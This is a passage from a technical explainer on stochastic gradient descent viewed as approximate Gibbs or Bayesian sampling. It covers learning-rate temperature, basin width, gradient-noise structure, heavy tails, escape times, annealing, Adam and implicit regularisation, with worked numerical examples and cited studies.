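θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + (h/2) · ĝₖ + √h · zₖ

where h is the step size, ĝₖ is a minibatch estimate of the gradient of the log posterior, and zₖ is fresh standard normal noise. The step contains two kinds of noise. The deliberate noise has variance h, while the minibatch noise has variance (h/2)²V, where V is the variance of ĝₖ. Suppose V is 400. At h = 0.01 both variances are 0.01. At h = 0.0001 the deliberate noise has variance 0.0001 and the minibatch noise 0.000001, only 1% as much. As the step size shrinks, the minibatch noise stops mattering, so its irregularities no longer distort the result. The algorithm therefore begins much like SGD and gradually turns into a sampler.

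Welling and Teh tried this on a model with two parameters whose posterior has two peaks. They used 100 data points, one per minibatch, and made 10,000 passes through the data while the step size h fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. The samples reproduced both peaks accurately. Smaller steps explore more slowly, so Welling and Teh suggest holding h constant once it is small enough.

In *Posterior sampling strategies based on discretized stochastic differential equations for machine learning* (2020), Heber, Trst’anová and Leimkuhler write the same method with an explicit temperature. Each step moves the weights by −h∇L and adds noise of variance 2Th. SGD moves them by −η∇L and adds noise of variance η²σ²/B. Setting h = η and equating the two variances gives T = ησ²/(2B) again.

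However, someone running SGLD can make the steps smaller and keep the temperature the same by adjusting the added noise, whereas in SGD a smaller η also lowers the temperature. The derivation above needs a small η, so it describes SGD best when the temperature is low. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, explain why this makes proofs difficult. The differential equation approximates SGD closely over any fixed period, but the time it needs to reach its stationary distribution grows exponentially as η falls, so small errors can build up before then.

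Azizian and colleagues analyse SGD's discrete steps directly, without approximating them by a differential equation. They prove that for small η, SGD's long-run visits to different minima follow a Gibbs-type distribution with η as the temperature. The energy of each minimum depends on the noise as well as the loss, so the quantity that SGD softly optimises need not be the loss itself.

### SGD as approximate Bayesian inference

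If minibatch noise already sets a temperature, it may be possible to sample a posterior approximately without adding any noise. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out how to choose the learning rate for this. They make four assumptions about SGD near a minimum:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian.
- Its covariance C is the same throughout the region that the weights visit.
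- The steps are small enough for the differential equation to apply.
- The loss in that region is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

Under these assumptions the stationary distribution is a bell curve centred on the minimum. C doesn't have to be the same in every direction. If A is the matrix of curvatures at the minimum, the covariance Σ of the weights satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (η/B) · C

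For a single weight with curvature λ and noise variance σ², this reduces to a variance of ησ²/(2Bλ), or T/λ. The posterior near the minimum is proportional to exp(−nλθ²/2), which has variance 1/(nλ). The variances match if T = 1/n, which requires η = 2B/(nσ²). For instance, with 50,000 examples, a batch size of 100 and σ² = 1, the learning rate must be 0.004.

With D weights, a single learning rate usually can't match the posterior in every direction. Mandt and colleagues proved that the learning rate with the smallest KL divergence from SGD's distribution to the posterior is 2BD/(n · Tr C), where Tr C is the sum of the noise variances. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, this rate again gives T = 1/n, and SGD matches the posterior exactly. Otherwise SGD's temperature is too high in some directions and too low in others. Replacing the learning rate with a matrix proportional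 to the inverse of C corrects this, and under the four assumptions SGD then samples the posterior exactly.

They tested the theory on three datasets, using linear regression to predict wine ratings and a property of proteins, and logistic regression to recognise skin in images. The weights' predicted covariance was close to the observed covariance. The algorithms' distributions matched the posterior much less consistently. The table gives the KL divergence from each distribution to the posterior, where zero is a perfect match.

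| Algorithm | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with the best single learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1,000.9 |
| SGD with the full matrix | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |

Ordinary SGD approximated the posterior poorly on two of the three problems, even with the learning rate chosen to fit. The matrix version did well but is impractical for large models, because a network with a million weights would need a matrix with a trillion entries. The models here had about a dozen weights at most, so these results provide little evidence about how closely SGD approximates the posterior of a neural network.

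The same theory covers SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Mandt and colleagues found that momentum changes the scale of the stationary distribution but not its shape. For the same η and B, carrying over 90% of each step makes the temperature ten times as high as it is without momentum.

Later work proves that a stationary distribution exists for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount and so have a single basin. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that two runs with different starting weights but the same sequence of examples approach each other exponentially fast if the learning rate η is small enough. The weights therefore settle into the same distribution wherever they start, with fluctuations proportional to √η. Li, Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees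 for High-Dimensional Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove a similar result for models with very many weights, again only for strongly convex losses. The loss of a neural network has many basins, and the four assumptions don't determine how SGD divides its time among them.

### Two basins

If SGD reaches the Gibbs distribution, that distribution determines how likely SGD is to be in each basin of the loss. Consider a loss with a single weight and two well-separated basins. The narrow basin has a minimum loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and the wide basin has a minimum loss of 0.01 and a curvature of 1. A maximiser would always choose the bottom of the narrow basin, because the loss is lowest there.

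Near the bottom of a basin with lowest loss L₀ and curvature λ, the Gibbs density is proportional to exp(−L₀/T) times a bell curve with variance T/λ. The area under this curve is exp(−L₀/T) · √(2πT/λ), so

(mass of the wide basin) / (mass of the narrow basin) = √(100/1) · exp(−0.01/T) = 10 · exp(−0.01/T)

The factor of 10 comes from the width of the basins and the exponential from their depth. At T = 0.01 the ratio is 3.7, so the weight is in the wide basin 79% of the time, despite its higher loss. At T = 0.001 the ratio is 0.0005, and the weight is almost always in the narrow basin. The two basins are equally likely at T = 0.0043.

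The batch size alone can determine which basin SGD favours. If σ² = 10 and η = 0.002, T is 0.01 at a batch size of 1 and 0.001 at a batch size of 10. This preference applies to the stationary distribution, which a run can take a very long time to reach if the barrier between the basins is high compared with T.

Width matters much more with more dimensions. Jastrzębski and colleagues give the general formula, in which the square root contains the determinant of each basin's curvature matrix, the product of its curvatures in all directions. If the wide basin has curvature 1 and the narrow one 100 in each of ten directions, the width factor is 10¹⁰. At T = 0.001, the wide basin then has about 450,000 times the mass of the narrow one, whereas with one direction it had almost none of the mass. Even a curvature only 10% lower in each of 1,000 directions gives a basin a width advantage of a factor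 of about 10²³.

Each curved direction also adds T/2 to the average loss. With 1,000 such directions and T = 0.001, the loss is typically about 0.5 above the bottom of the basin, so a difference of 0.01 between the bottoms of two basins looks small by comparison. When there are many curved directions, SGD can reach a very low training loss only if the temperature is very low.

The formula fails in directions where the loss hardly changes, because the width factor goes to infinity as the curvature goes to zero. Overparameterised networks have many such directions. Smith and Le, who use the same factor to compare models, propose leaving out directions whose curvature is below the strength of the penalty on large weights. In those directions the penalty limits how far the weights can spread, so the base distribution determines the width of the basin.

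The width of a basin also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Measuring a weight in units ten times as large divides its range by ten and multiplies its curvature by 100, although the network computes the same functions. Smith and Le point out that the penalty must also be rescaled to keep the model the same, and that this cancels the effect of the change in curvature. A basin is therefore wide or narrow only relative to a base distribution, which fits the definition of soft optimisation.

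### What finite steps change

The Gibbs formula assumes very small steps, but for a quadratic loss we can calculate what steps of any size do. Let the loss be λθ²/2, with a single weight θ, and let the gradient noise have variance σ² (taking B = 1). Each step is then

θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₖ − ηξₖ

The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds new noise. In the stationary distribution the variance v is the same before and after a step, so v = (1 − ηλ)²v + η²σ². Solving for v gives

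v = ησ² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

The Gibbs variance is ησ²/(2λ). The exact variance is larger by a factor of 2/(2 − ηλ), which is close to 1 for small steps and grows without limit as ηλ approaches 2. Beyond that point, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous error, so the weight diverges. The table gives both variances for λ = σ² = 1.

| Learning rate η | Exact variance | Gibbs variance |
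|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 9 | 0.9 |

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) derived the exact result for any number of dimensions in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* and checked it in simulations. They set λ = σ² = 1 and measured the variance of the weight after 1,000 steps in 10,000 independent runs. The exact formula agreed with the measurements at every stable learning rate, while the continuous-time formula underestimated the variance by more as η rose.

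Finite steps also give different directions different temperatures, even when the noise is uniform. In a Gibbs distribution, the variance times the curvature equals T in every direction. Liu and colleagues simulated a bowl with curvature 1 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. At η = 1.8 and σ² = 1, their formula gives an effective temperature of 9 in the steep direction and 0.99 in the shallow one, while the Gibbs formula gives 0.9 for both. SGD still has a stable distribution and is soft, but it is much softer in steep directions than the Gibbs formula predicts.

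This noise is a problem for developers who want the lowest possible loss. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same one-weight calculation to explain why image generators trained with a constant learning rate stop short of the optimum. A common remedy is to use a running average of the recent weights instead of the latest ones. By the paper's formula, if ηλ = 0.1 and the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, the variance of the average is about 9% of the variance of the weights. SGD may therefore sample at one temperature while the averaged network that people end up using has the much smaller spread of a colder distribution.

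Finite steps can change the outcome of the two-basin example too. With η = 0.002 and σ²/B = 10, the temperature is 0.01 and ηλ is 0.2 in the narrow basin, so the Gibbs formula is a fair approximation. With η = 0.02 and σ²/B = 1, the temperature is still 0.01, but ηλ in the narrow basin rises to 2. The fluctuations there grow until the weight escapes, while the wide basin, where ηλ is 0.02, remains stable. The Gibbs formula predicts in both cases that the weight will spend 21% of its time in the narrow basin, but in the second case it can't settle there.

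## Where real SGD departs from Gibbs sampling

The Gibbs formula assumes that the steps are small, that the gradient noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point, and that the run is long enough that the starting weights no longer affect the result. Real networks violate all of these assumptions. In most cases SGD stays random and still favours low loss but samples from a different distribution, though in one case it can stop sampling altogether.

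### Noise that follows the curvature

With squared error, the gradient from one training example is the network's error on that example times the gradient of its output. From this, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derived an approximate formula for the noise near a minimum:

C ≈ 2L · A

where C is the covariance of the noise from a single example, L is the loss (half the mean squared error) and A is the matrix of curvatures. If the output is sensitive to the weights in some direction, the loss curves steeply in that direction and the examples also disagree most about it, so steep directions are noisy. The derivation assumes that the size of an example's error is unrelated to its output gradient. Mori and colleagues checked this on a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. The exact and approximate matrices had similar eigenvalues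 throughout training, except for the very smallest ones. Huang and Deng warn that approximations of this kind can be poor in practice.

Suppose for now that L is roughly constant, so C = cA for some number c. The quadratic formula from the previous section, ΣA + AΣ = (η/B) · C, then has the solution

Σ = ηc/(2B) times the identity matrix

SGD therefore spreads equally far in every direction, whereas the Gibbs variance is T/λ, which is smaller in steeper directions. If one direction has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1, the Gibbs variance in the steep direction is 1% of that in the shallow one. SGD has the same variance in both, as if the temperature were 100 times higher in the steep direction. Near such a minimum, the probability of a setting of the weights depends on its distance from the minimum instead of its loss. Moving a given distance in the steep direction raises the loss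 100 times as much as moving the same distance in the shallow one, but SGD is equally likely to do either.

The equal spread doesn't extend to perfectly flat directions. The curvature and the noise are both zero there, so SGD doesn't move along them, while a Gibbs sampler would spread out as far as the penalty on large weights allowed. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) lists getting stuck along such directions among the ways SGD differs from a Bayesian learner.

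In large networks, SGD adds no noise in many directions of weight space. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the noise in small image classifiers and found that it covered only 0.3% to 2% of directions. Overparameterisation alone keeps this share small, because the noise is a combination of the n example gradients' deviations from their average and so can cover at most n − 1 directions. With 50,000 examples and 10 million weights, that is at most 0.5%.

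### Noise that dies out

If the network fits every example exactly, the factor L in the formula for C is zero. Every example's gradient is also zero, so there is no noise.

Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts wx for an input x, and there are two training examples: x = 1 with answer 2, and x = 3 with answer 6. The weight w = 2 fits both. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step, the first example moves w 10% of the way to 2 and the second moves it 90% of the way, so w converges to 2 regardless of the order of the examples. If the second answer is 7 instead, the first example still moves w towards 2, but the second moves it towards 7/3. The weight then keeps moving between these values, so its stationary distribution is spread out, whereas in the first case it is concentrated at 2.

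Mori and colleagues measured the noise while training a fully connected network on pictures of clothing and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In both, the noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training but not early on. Chaudhari and Soatto had concluded that the noise hardly depends on the weights, because its eigenvalues looked almost the same at 20%, 40% and 100% of training. Mori and colleagues' test is more direct because they tracked the total noise and the loss after every pass through the data.

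If the noise is proportional to the loss, the stationary distribution changes shape. For a single weight with curvature λ, balancing the downhill flow against the spreading, as in the Gibbs derivation, gives

ρ(θ) ∝ L(θ)^(−φ), with φ = 1 + B/(ηλ)

Unlike the Gibbs density, which depends on differences in loss, this density depends on ratios of losses. If φ = 11, doubling the loss divides the density by 2,048, whether the loss rises from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 1 to 2. Mori and colleagues ran SGD on a linear regression with one weight and found exponents close to this prediction. The labels in that test were random, so the loss could never reach zero. If the loss can reach zero, the density grows so fast near the minimum that all the probability concentrates on the weights that fit perfectly. The density ratio over weights then has no upper bound, as with a quantilizer restricted to perfect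 fits.

An absorbing state is one that a random process can enter but never leave. Zhang and Martiniani (2024), in *Absorbing state dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, studied one in a model of spheres in a box, where each sphere stands for a neural network's responses to one class of inputs. At every step the algorithm picks a random batch of overlapping pairs and pushes the spheres in each pair apart. If the spheres fill less than about 64% of the space, the algorithm eventually removes every overlap and all movement stops. Above that, they keep moving indefinitely. The model contains no neural network, but as in the one-weight example, SGD stops if it can satisfy every constraint and otherwise keeps sampling.

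Some common training choices prevent the gradient noise from vanishing. A penalty on large weights usually keeps the network slightly away from a perfect fit, and the usual classification loss approaches zero without reaching it. Some researchers also add fresh random errors to the labels at every step. Huang and Deng explain that the weights then continue to fluctuate around the set of perfect fits and drift slowly along it. Without such measures, an overparameterised run still stops at a random point, which depends on the starting weights and the order of the minibatches, but that point isn't a draw from a Gibbs distribution. The posterior claim could still hold, because it concerns repeated runs from random starts.

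### Circulating currents

In the Gibbs derivation, the downhill flow of probability at every point cancelled the spreading caused by noise. A distribution can also stay constant without this cancellation if probability flows in closed loops, as the water level in a stirred cup stays the same while the water circulates.

Suppose a loss is shallow from left to right and steep from top to bottom, and the noise only pushes the weights along the diagonal between top right and bottom left. If the noise pushes the weights from the minimum to the top right, the gradient brings them back, first quickly downwards and then slowly to the left, so they trace a clockwise loop. A push to the bottom left also produces a clockwise loop. Over many steps the weights circulate around the minimum, even though the probability of finding them in any given place doesn't change.

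Chaudhari and Soatto treat the general case by defining a potential Φ, with the stationary distribution written as exp(−Φ/T). They prove that Φ equals the loss only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. SGD therefore softly optimises Φ, whose lowest points may not be minima of the loss. In one of their examples, which has two weights, a strong circulating force makes SGD loop around a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Their general proof assumes that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the circulating force neither concentrates probability nor spreads it out.

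They describe circulation as a consequence of unequal noise, but their formula for a quadratic bowl implies that unequal noise causes circulation only when it is tilted relative to the curvature, like the diagonal pushes in the example. Noise exactly proportional to curvature gives the equal spread described above, with no circulation. The strength of the currents therefore depends on how far real noise departs from the formula C ≈ 2L · A.

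Chaudhari and Soatto tested for circulation by training a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 passes through the data. Movement around a loop would make the weights oscillate slowly and regularly. They found slow components in the movement, and correlations between weights thousands of passes apart, which random jitter around a minimum would not produce. But the slow components had no sharp peaks, and a gradual drift along nearly flat directions could look similar, so this is at best suggestive evidence of circulation.

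### The dispute over heavy tails

The calculations so far treat the noise as roughly Gaussian. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that it isn't and proposed that it follows an α-stable distribution, which is Gaussian when α = 2. If α is below 2, the probability of a noise value larger than x shrinks only like x^(−α), and the variance is infinite.

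Under such a law, a single large push can move the weights out of a basin. Huang and Deng explain that the average escape time then depends mainly on the basin's width and hardly on its depth. SGD would still stay longer in some basins than in others, but a basin's low loss would matter much less.

Increasing the batch size should help distinguish the two kinds of noise. Averaging over 64 examples makes bell-shaped noise eight times smaller, but noise with α = 1.5 only four times smaller, and leaves the latter's shape unchanged. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the noise stays far from a bell curve even with larger batches. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) reports the opposite, and objects that the usual estimate of α assumes the noise is α-stable. *Eliminating Sharp Minima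 from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) applied four methods to its image classifiers and found light tails, between a normal and a lognormal distribution.

The evidence for heavy tails is more consistent in language models. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found them when training a small GPT-style model on web text, but it estimated α with Şimşekli and colleagues' method, so the same objection applies. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a model with 70 million weights on 1.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and its measurements are consistent with α of about 1.5. Huang and Deng mention a possible explanation unrelated to SGD, which is that a few words are extremely common and most are rare, so a rare word can produce an unusual gradient.

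The variance can't be infinite for a fixed training set, because there are only finitely many possible minibatches. The practical question is whether the power law extends to pushes large enough to affect training.

The weights can have heavy tails even if the data does not, as *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) demonstrates for linear regression on normally distributed data. With one weight and one example per step, each step multiplies the current error by 1 − ηx² and adds some noise. This factor usually shrinks the error, but an unusually large x makes it less than −1, so the error grows, and a few such inputs in a row can move the weight far from the minimum. Because the random factor multiplies the error, the noise in each step grows with distance from the minimum. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) derives the same pattern near minima in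 general, where the variance of the noise is a quadratic function of the weight's position.

### A Gibbs law with a different energy

The Gibbs-type law of Azizian and colleagues survives some of these complications, because its energy reflects the noise as well as the loss. Their main assumptions are:

- The loss is smooth and grows without limit as the weights move away from the origin.
- The critical points, where the gradient is zero, form a finite number of connected regions.
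- The noise averages zero, has light tails and is present in every direction at every point.
- Far from the origin, the gradient is large compared with the noise.
- Noise can carry the weights from any critical region to any other at a finite cost, in the sense explained below.

They then prove four theorems about SGD with a small, constant learning rate η. The share of time that SGD spends near a critical region i is roughly proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/η), where Eᵢ is the region's energy. For every region of saddle points or maxima, there is a region of minima that SGD visits exponentially more often. The probability of finding SGD away from all critical regions is exponentially small in 1/η. As η falls, nearly all the probability concentrates on the region or regions with the lowest energy.

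The energy of a region is the lowest total action of a set of moves that leads from every other region into it. The action of a path measures how unlikely SGD is to follow it, and the probability falls exponentially as the action grows. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each direction, a path that moves with velocity v at a point where the gradient is ∇L adds |v + ∇L|²/(2σ²) to the action per unit of time. Moving downhill with v = −∇L adds nothing, since SGD would do that without any noise. The path up with the least action is the same path in reverse, with v = ∇L. This adds 2|∇L|²/σ² per unit of time while the loss rises at a rate of |∇L|², so each unit of loss climbed adds 2/σ² to the action.

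If σ² is the same everywhere, the energy works out as 2L/σ² plus a constant. The share of time is then proportional to exp(−2L/(ησ²)), which is the Gibbs distribution again, with T = ησ²/2 for a batch size of 1. If σ² varies, the region with the lowest energy may not have the lowest loss. Suppose one basin has a minimum loss of 0, another has a minimum loss of 0.01, and the ridge between them has a loss of 0.05. With σ² = 1 everywhere, leaving the lower basin costs 0.10 and leaving the higher one costs 0.08. At η = 0.01, SGD spends exp(0.02/0.01), or about 7, times as long in the lower basin. Now halve σ² in the higher basin. Leaving it then costs 0.16, and SGD spends exp(0.06/0.01), or about 400, times as long there, despite its higher loss. (These figures ignore the widths of the basins, which matter less and less as η falls.)

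SGD tends to stay where the noise is weak. Azizian and colleagues also consider noise proportional to both the loss and the curvature, as Mori and colleagues proposed. With this noise, how long SGD stays in a basin depends strongly on the basin's flatness and less on its depth, which matters only through the logarithm of the loss.

They illustrate the theory with the Himmelblau function, a standard test problem with two variables and nine critical points, four of which are minima. They ran SGD with η = 0.01 for 20,000 steps and plotted 1,000 samples, whose distribution closely resembled the predicted one. But all four minima have a loss of zero, so the test doesn't show whether the theory correctly predicts which minima SGD is more likely to end up in when their depths differ.

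The theorems' assumptions exclude several features of real training. A network that can fit every example has no gradient noise at its best weights. In an overparameterised network, most directions have no noise at any weights, because minibatch noise spans at most n − 1 directions, where n is the number of training examples. The assumptions also rule out heavy-tailed noise. Many networks have weights that can be rescaled without changing the output, so without a penalty on large weights, there are directions in which the loss does not grow. The theorems therefore apply best to models with such a penalty, more examples than weights, and training errors that never reach zero.

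### How long equilibrium takes

A stationary distribution describes a training run only if the run lasts long enough to reach it. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proved that SGD needs roughly exp(E/η) steps on average to find the lowest minimum. E depends on the hardest obstacle the run may have to overcome, including traps off the direct route.

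They tested this on a function of two variables with three minima, starting near the middle one. Some runs went straight to the lowest minimum, but others first fell into the minimum on the other side and had to climb out, and these detours accounted for most of the average time to reach the lowest minimum. With 500 runs at each learning rate η, the logarithm of the average time rose almost linearly with 1/η, as the theory predicts.

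In the two-basin example with σ² = 1, the effective barrier from the higher basin to the lower one is 0.08. Ignoring constant factors, the time to cross it is as follows.

| Learning rate η | Steps to reach the lower basin |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,000 |
| 0.005 | 9 million |
| 0.0025 | 80 trillion |

Halving η squares the number of steps needed to cross the ridge. A training run of 200 passes through 50,000 examples with a batch size of 100 takes 100,000 steps. At η = 0.01 this run would cross the ridge many times, but at η = 0.005 it would almost certainly finish in the basin where it started.

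Mori and colleagues derived a different escape rate, using noise proportional to the loss. By their formula, the time to escape from a minimum with loss L₀ over a saddle with loss L₁ is proportional to

(L₁/L₀)^(B/(ηλ) + 1 − m/2)

where λ is the curvature along the escape route and m is the number of directions with substantial curvature. Suppose the exponent is 16. If L₀ = 0.01 and L₁ = 0.02, the factor is about 65,000. If L₀ = 0.001 and L₁ = 0.011, the barrier is just as high, but the factor is about 5 × 10¹⁶. As L₀ approaches zero, escape becomes impossible, because there is no noise left to drive it. Huang and Deng describe this as a power law in the learning rate. It is a power law in the ratio of the losses, though, and since η is in the exponent, the time still grows exponentially with 1/η.

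Mori and colleagues checked the formula on a network with ten hidden units by measuring how long SGD took to first exceed a chosen loss, averaged over 100 runs. The times followed a power law with the predicted exponents when the researchers set m to 9. They could only estimate m as roughly 10 from the curvatures, so they partly fitted the value of 9 to the results. Exceeding a chosen loss is also not quite the same as crossing into another basin.

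Large networks may have fewer barriers than these examples suggest. Huang and Deng describe experiments where a curved path of nearly constant low loss connects separately trained networks. They also cite a proof that, in some sufficiently overparameterised networks, all the weights below any given loss form a single connected region. SGD could in principle travel between solutions without climbing. But the paths run along flat valleys, where the noise is weakest. In a direction with curvature λ, the effect of the starting point takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to fade. With a learning rate η of 0.1, that is one step for a curvature of 10 and 100,000 for a curvature of 0.0001. A run can therefore reach equilibrium in steep directions while its position in flat ones still depends on the initial weights.

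### Learning-rate decay as annealing

Lowering η during training resembles annealing, the slow cooling of a heated metal so that its atoms settle into a low-energy arrangement. The theorems above then no longer apply. Azizian and colleagues note that if η falls to zero at a suitable rate, SGD converges to a single critical region that depends on the starting weights. They know of no result that gives the probability of reaching each region.

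In the two-basin example, suppose η falls slowly and the run spends about 100,000 steps near each value. SGD can cross from the higher basin to the lower one as long as exp(0.08/η) is below 100,000, or until η falls to about 0.007. At that point the higher basin holds about 5% of the probability. Further cooling shrinks the fluctuations within each basin but can't move the weights between them, so about 5% of runs still end in the higher basin. At a final learning rate of 0.0001, the stationary distribution would give that basin a probability of about exp(−200). This suggests that annealed SGD remains soft in its choice of basin even when its final temperature is close to zero.

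The same reasoning helps explain why cooling is so much faster than a small fixed learning rate in Ozgul and colleagues' result on losses that split into small blocks. Every curved direction adds to the average loss, so SGD needs a temperature of about ε/d to end within ε of the lowest loss in d dimensions. If SGD runs at that temperature from the start, it takes time exponential in d to cross a barrier of fixed height.

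A rough calculation shows why cooling avoids this. Suppose each of d blocks has a good basin and a bad one, with losses that differ by Δ and a barrier of height H. At temperature T, about d · exp(−Δ/T) blocks are in the bad basin, so T = Δ/log d is cold enough to leave only about one there. Crossing a barrier at that temperature takes about exp(H/T) = d^(H/Δ) steps, which is polynomial in d. Nearly all the blocks can therefore reach their good basins at this temperature, and further cooling then settles each block within its basin.

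Ozgul and colleagues' proof divides the cooling into phases. Each phase ends with a distribution whose density ratio to the next phase's target is bounded, so the next phase doesn't start too far from its target. With a suitable schedule, SGD finds a nearly optimal point with probability at least two thirds. The algorithm doesn't need the blocks as input. However, extending the result from an idealised continuous process to SGD's discrete steps requires an additional assumption. No schedule can be fast on every loss unless problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable are easy. The weights in a neural network interact strongly, and it isn't known whether neural network losses are close enough to the class the proof covers for the result to apply.

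### Adam and training on fresh data

Developers train most language models with Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient, so steep and noisy directions get smaller steps. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) compared raw gradients with AdamW's updates in a 124-million-weight language model. The gradients were much stronger in a few directions than in the rest. AdamW's updates were more even across directions, but not completely even.

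The quadratic formula indicates how this changes the temperature. Suppose each weight has its own curvature λ and a noise variance c proportional to λ, and Adam divides its step by √c. This divides the pull towards the minimum by √c and the variance of the noise in each step by c. The stationary variance is then proportional to √c/λ, and therefore to 1/√λ. The table compares a weight with curvature 100 to one with curvature 1.

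| Method | Variance of the steep weight relative to the shallow one | Relative temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampling | 1/100 | 1 |
| Adam | 1/10 | 10 |
| SGD | 1 | 100 |

In this simplified model, Adam is halfway between SGD and a Gibbs sampler on a logarithmic scale. Dividing by c instead of √c would give the Gibbs distribution exactly, as in the matrix version of SGD that Mandt and colleagues proposed. The calculation leaves out Adam's momentum and the interactions between weights. If a gradient and its noise shrink together, Adam's steps stay about the same size, so the argument that SGD stops at a perfect fit doesn't directly apply to Adam.

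Large language models usually see most of their training data only once, so each minibatch is a fresh sample, and its gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the expected loss on new text. That expected loss replaces the training loss in the formulas above. The gradient noise can't vanish, because no model can predict every next word with certainty. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* found that the noise also varies in strength, growing in proportion to the size of the gradient.

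Single-pass training therefore avoids the absorbing state, but the amount of data limits the number of steps. The training run with 124 million weights took about 16,000 steps. In that many steps, plain SGD with a constant learning rate could settle only in directions where ηλ is greater than about 1/16,000. In flatter directions, the final weights would still depend on their initial values.

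## The preferences that step size and noise add

Even where SGD has too little noise to reach equilibrium, finite steps and gradient noise can push the weights steadily towards some solutions and away from others. If SGD therefore behaves as though it were minimising the loss L plus an extra term R, it is an ordinary optimiser with a different target, rather than one that chooses among solutions at random.

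### The loss that finite steps minimise

Each gradient descent step follows a straight line, although the slope changes along the way. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) worked out which loss would produce the same path if the weights followed its slope continuously.

One full-batch step takes the weights from θ to θ − η∇L. If they followed the slope of L continuously for the same time η, they would end at about

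θ − η∇L + (η²/2) · A∇L

where A is the matrix of curvatures. The last term corrects for the changing slope, and the discrete step lacks it. Adding R to the loss moves the end of the continuous path by −η∇R, which cancels the correction if ∇R = (η/2) · A∇L. Since A∇L is half the gradient of |∇L|², the required R is (η/4)|∇L|². Up to smaller corrections, gradient descent therefore follows the slope of

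L(θ) + (η/4) · |∇L(θ)|²

For the quadratic loss L = λθ²/2 with ηλ = 0.2, one step multiplies θ by 0.8. The continuous path on L multiplies it by 0.819, and the continuous path on the modified loss multiplies it by 0.803.

The extra term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so L and the modified loss have the same global minima. Barrett and Dherin also prove that local minima of L remain local minima. The penalty therefore doesn't help a run escape a bad basin, but it can change which of many perfect fits the run reaches.

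The tiny network from the introduction, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, illustrates this. Suppose it has to turn 1 into 6, so its error is r = 6 − ab. A step adds ηrb to a and ηra to b, which multiplies b² − a² by 1 − η²r². The continuous path on L would leave b² − a² unchanged. From (1, 3) with η = 0.1, the first step reduces b² − a² from 8 to 7.28. At a perfect fit, the curvature across the set of solutions is a² + b². The run involves no randomness, and it ends with a curvature of 14.0, whereas the continuous path would end at 14.4.

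### The penalty from minibatches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD that shuffles the data and uses every example once per pass. Suppose a pass has m minibatches. Each step slightly changes the gradients of the minibatches that come later. On average over all orders, every pair of different minibatches contributes equally, but no minibatch ever changes its own gradient. The continuous path on L does include these self-effects, so their absence acts as a penalty on each minibatch's gradient. The average path follows the slope of

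L + (η/4m) · (|∇L₁|² + … + |∇Lₘ|²)

If B is small compared with the training set, this is approximately

L + (η/4)|∇L|² + (η/4B) · Tr C

where Tr C is the total variance of the single-example gradients. The last term penalises weights at which the examples disagree about which way to move.

We can check the formula on the earlier one-weight model, with the answer 2 for x = 1 and 7 for x = 3. The ordinary loss is lowest at w = 2.300. With η = 0.1 and one example per step, the modified loss is lowest at w = 2.309, and the exact long-run average of w at the end of a pass is 2.313. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the shift and most of its size.

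Smith and colleagues' derivation assumes that ηm, the step size times the number of batches per epoch, is small, which they admit is an extreme approximation. For 50,000 images, a batch size of 128 and η = 0.1, ηm is about 39. The result also describes only the average over batch orders and doesn't cover how much individual runs vary.

Both this penalty and the temperature of the Gibbs claim depend on η/B, so experiments that vary only this ratio can't distinguish their effects. Smith and colleagues tried to separate them by taking n smaller steps on each minibatch before moving to the next. To leading order, this gives the same temperature as a single step of the combined length but makes the penalty n times weaker. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per minibatch to 88.8% with 16, at the best learning rate for each. This drop is hard to explain by temperature alone. But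 repeated steps also became unstable at smaller learning rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the penalty from the effects of instability.

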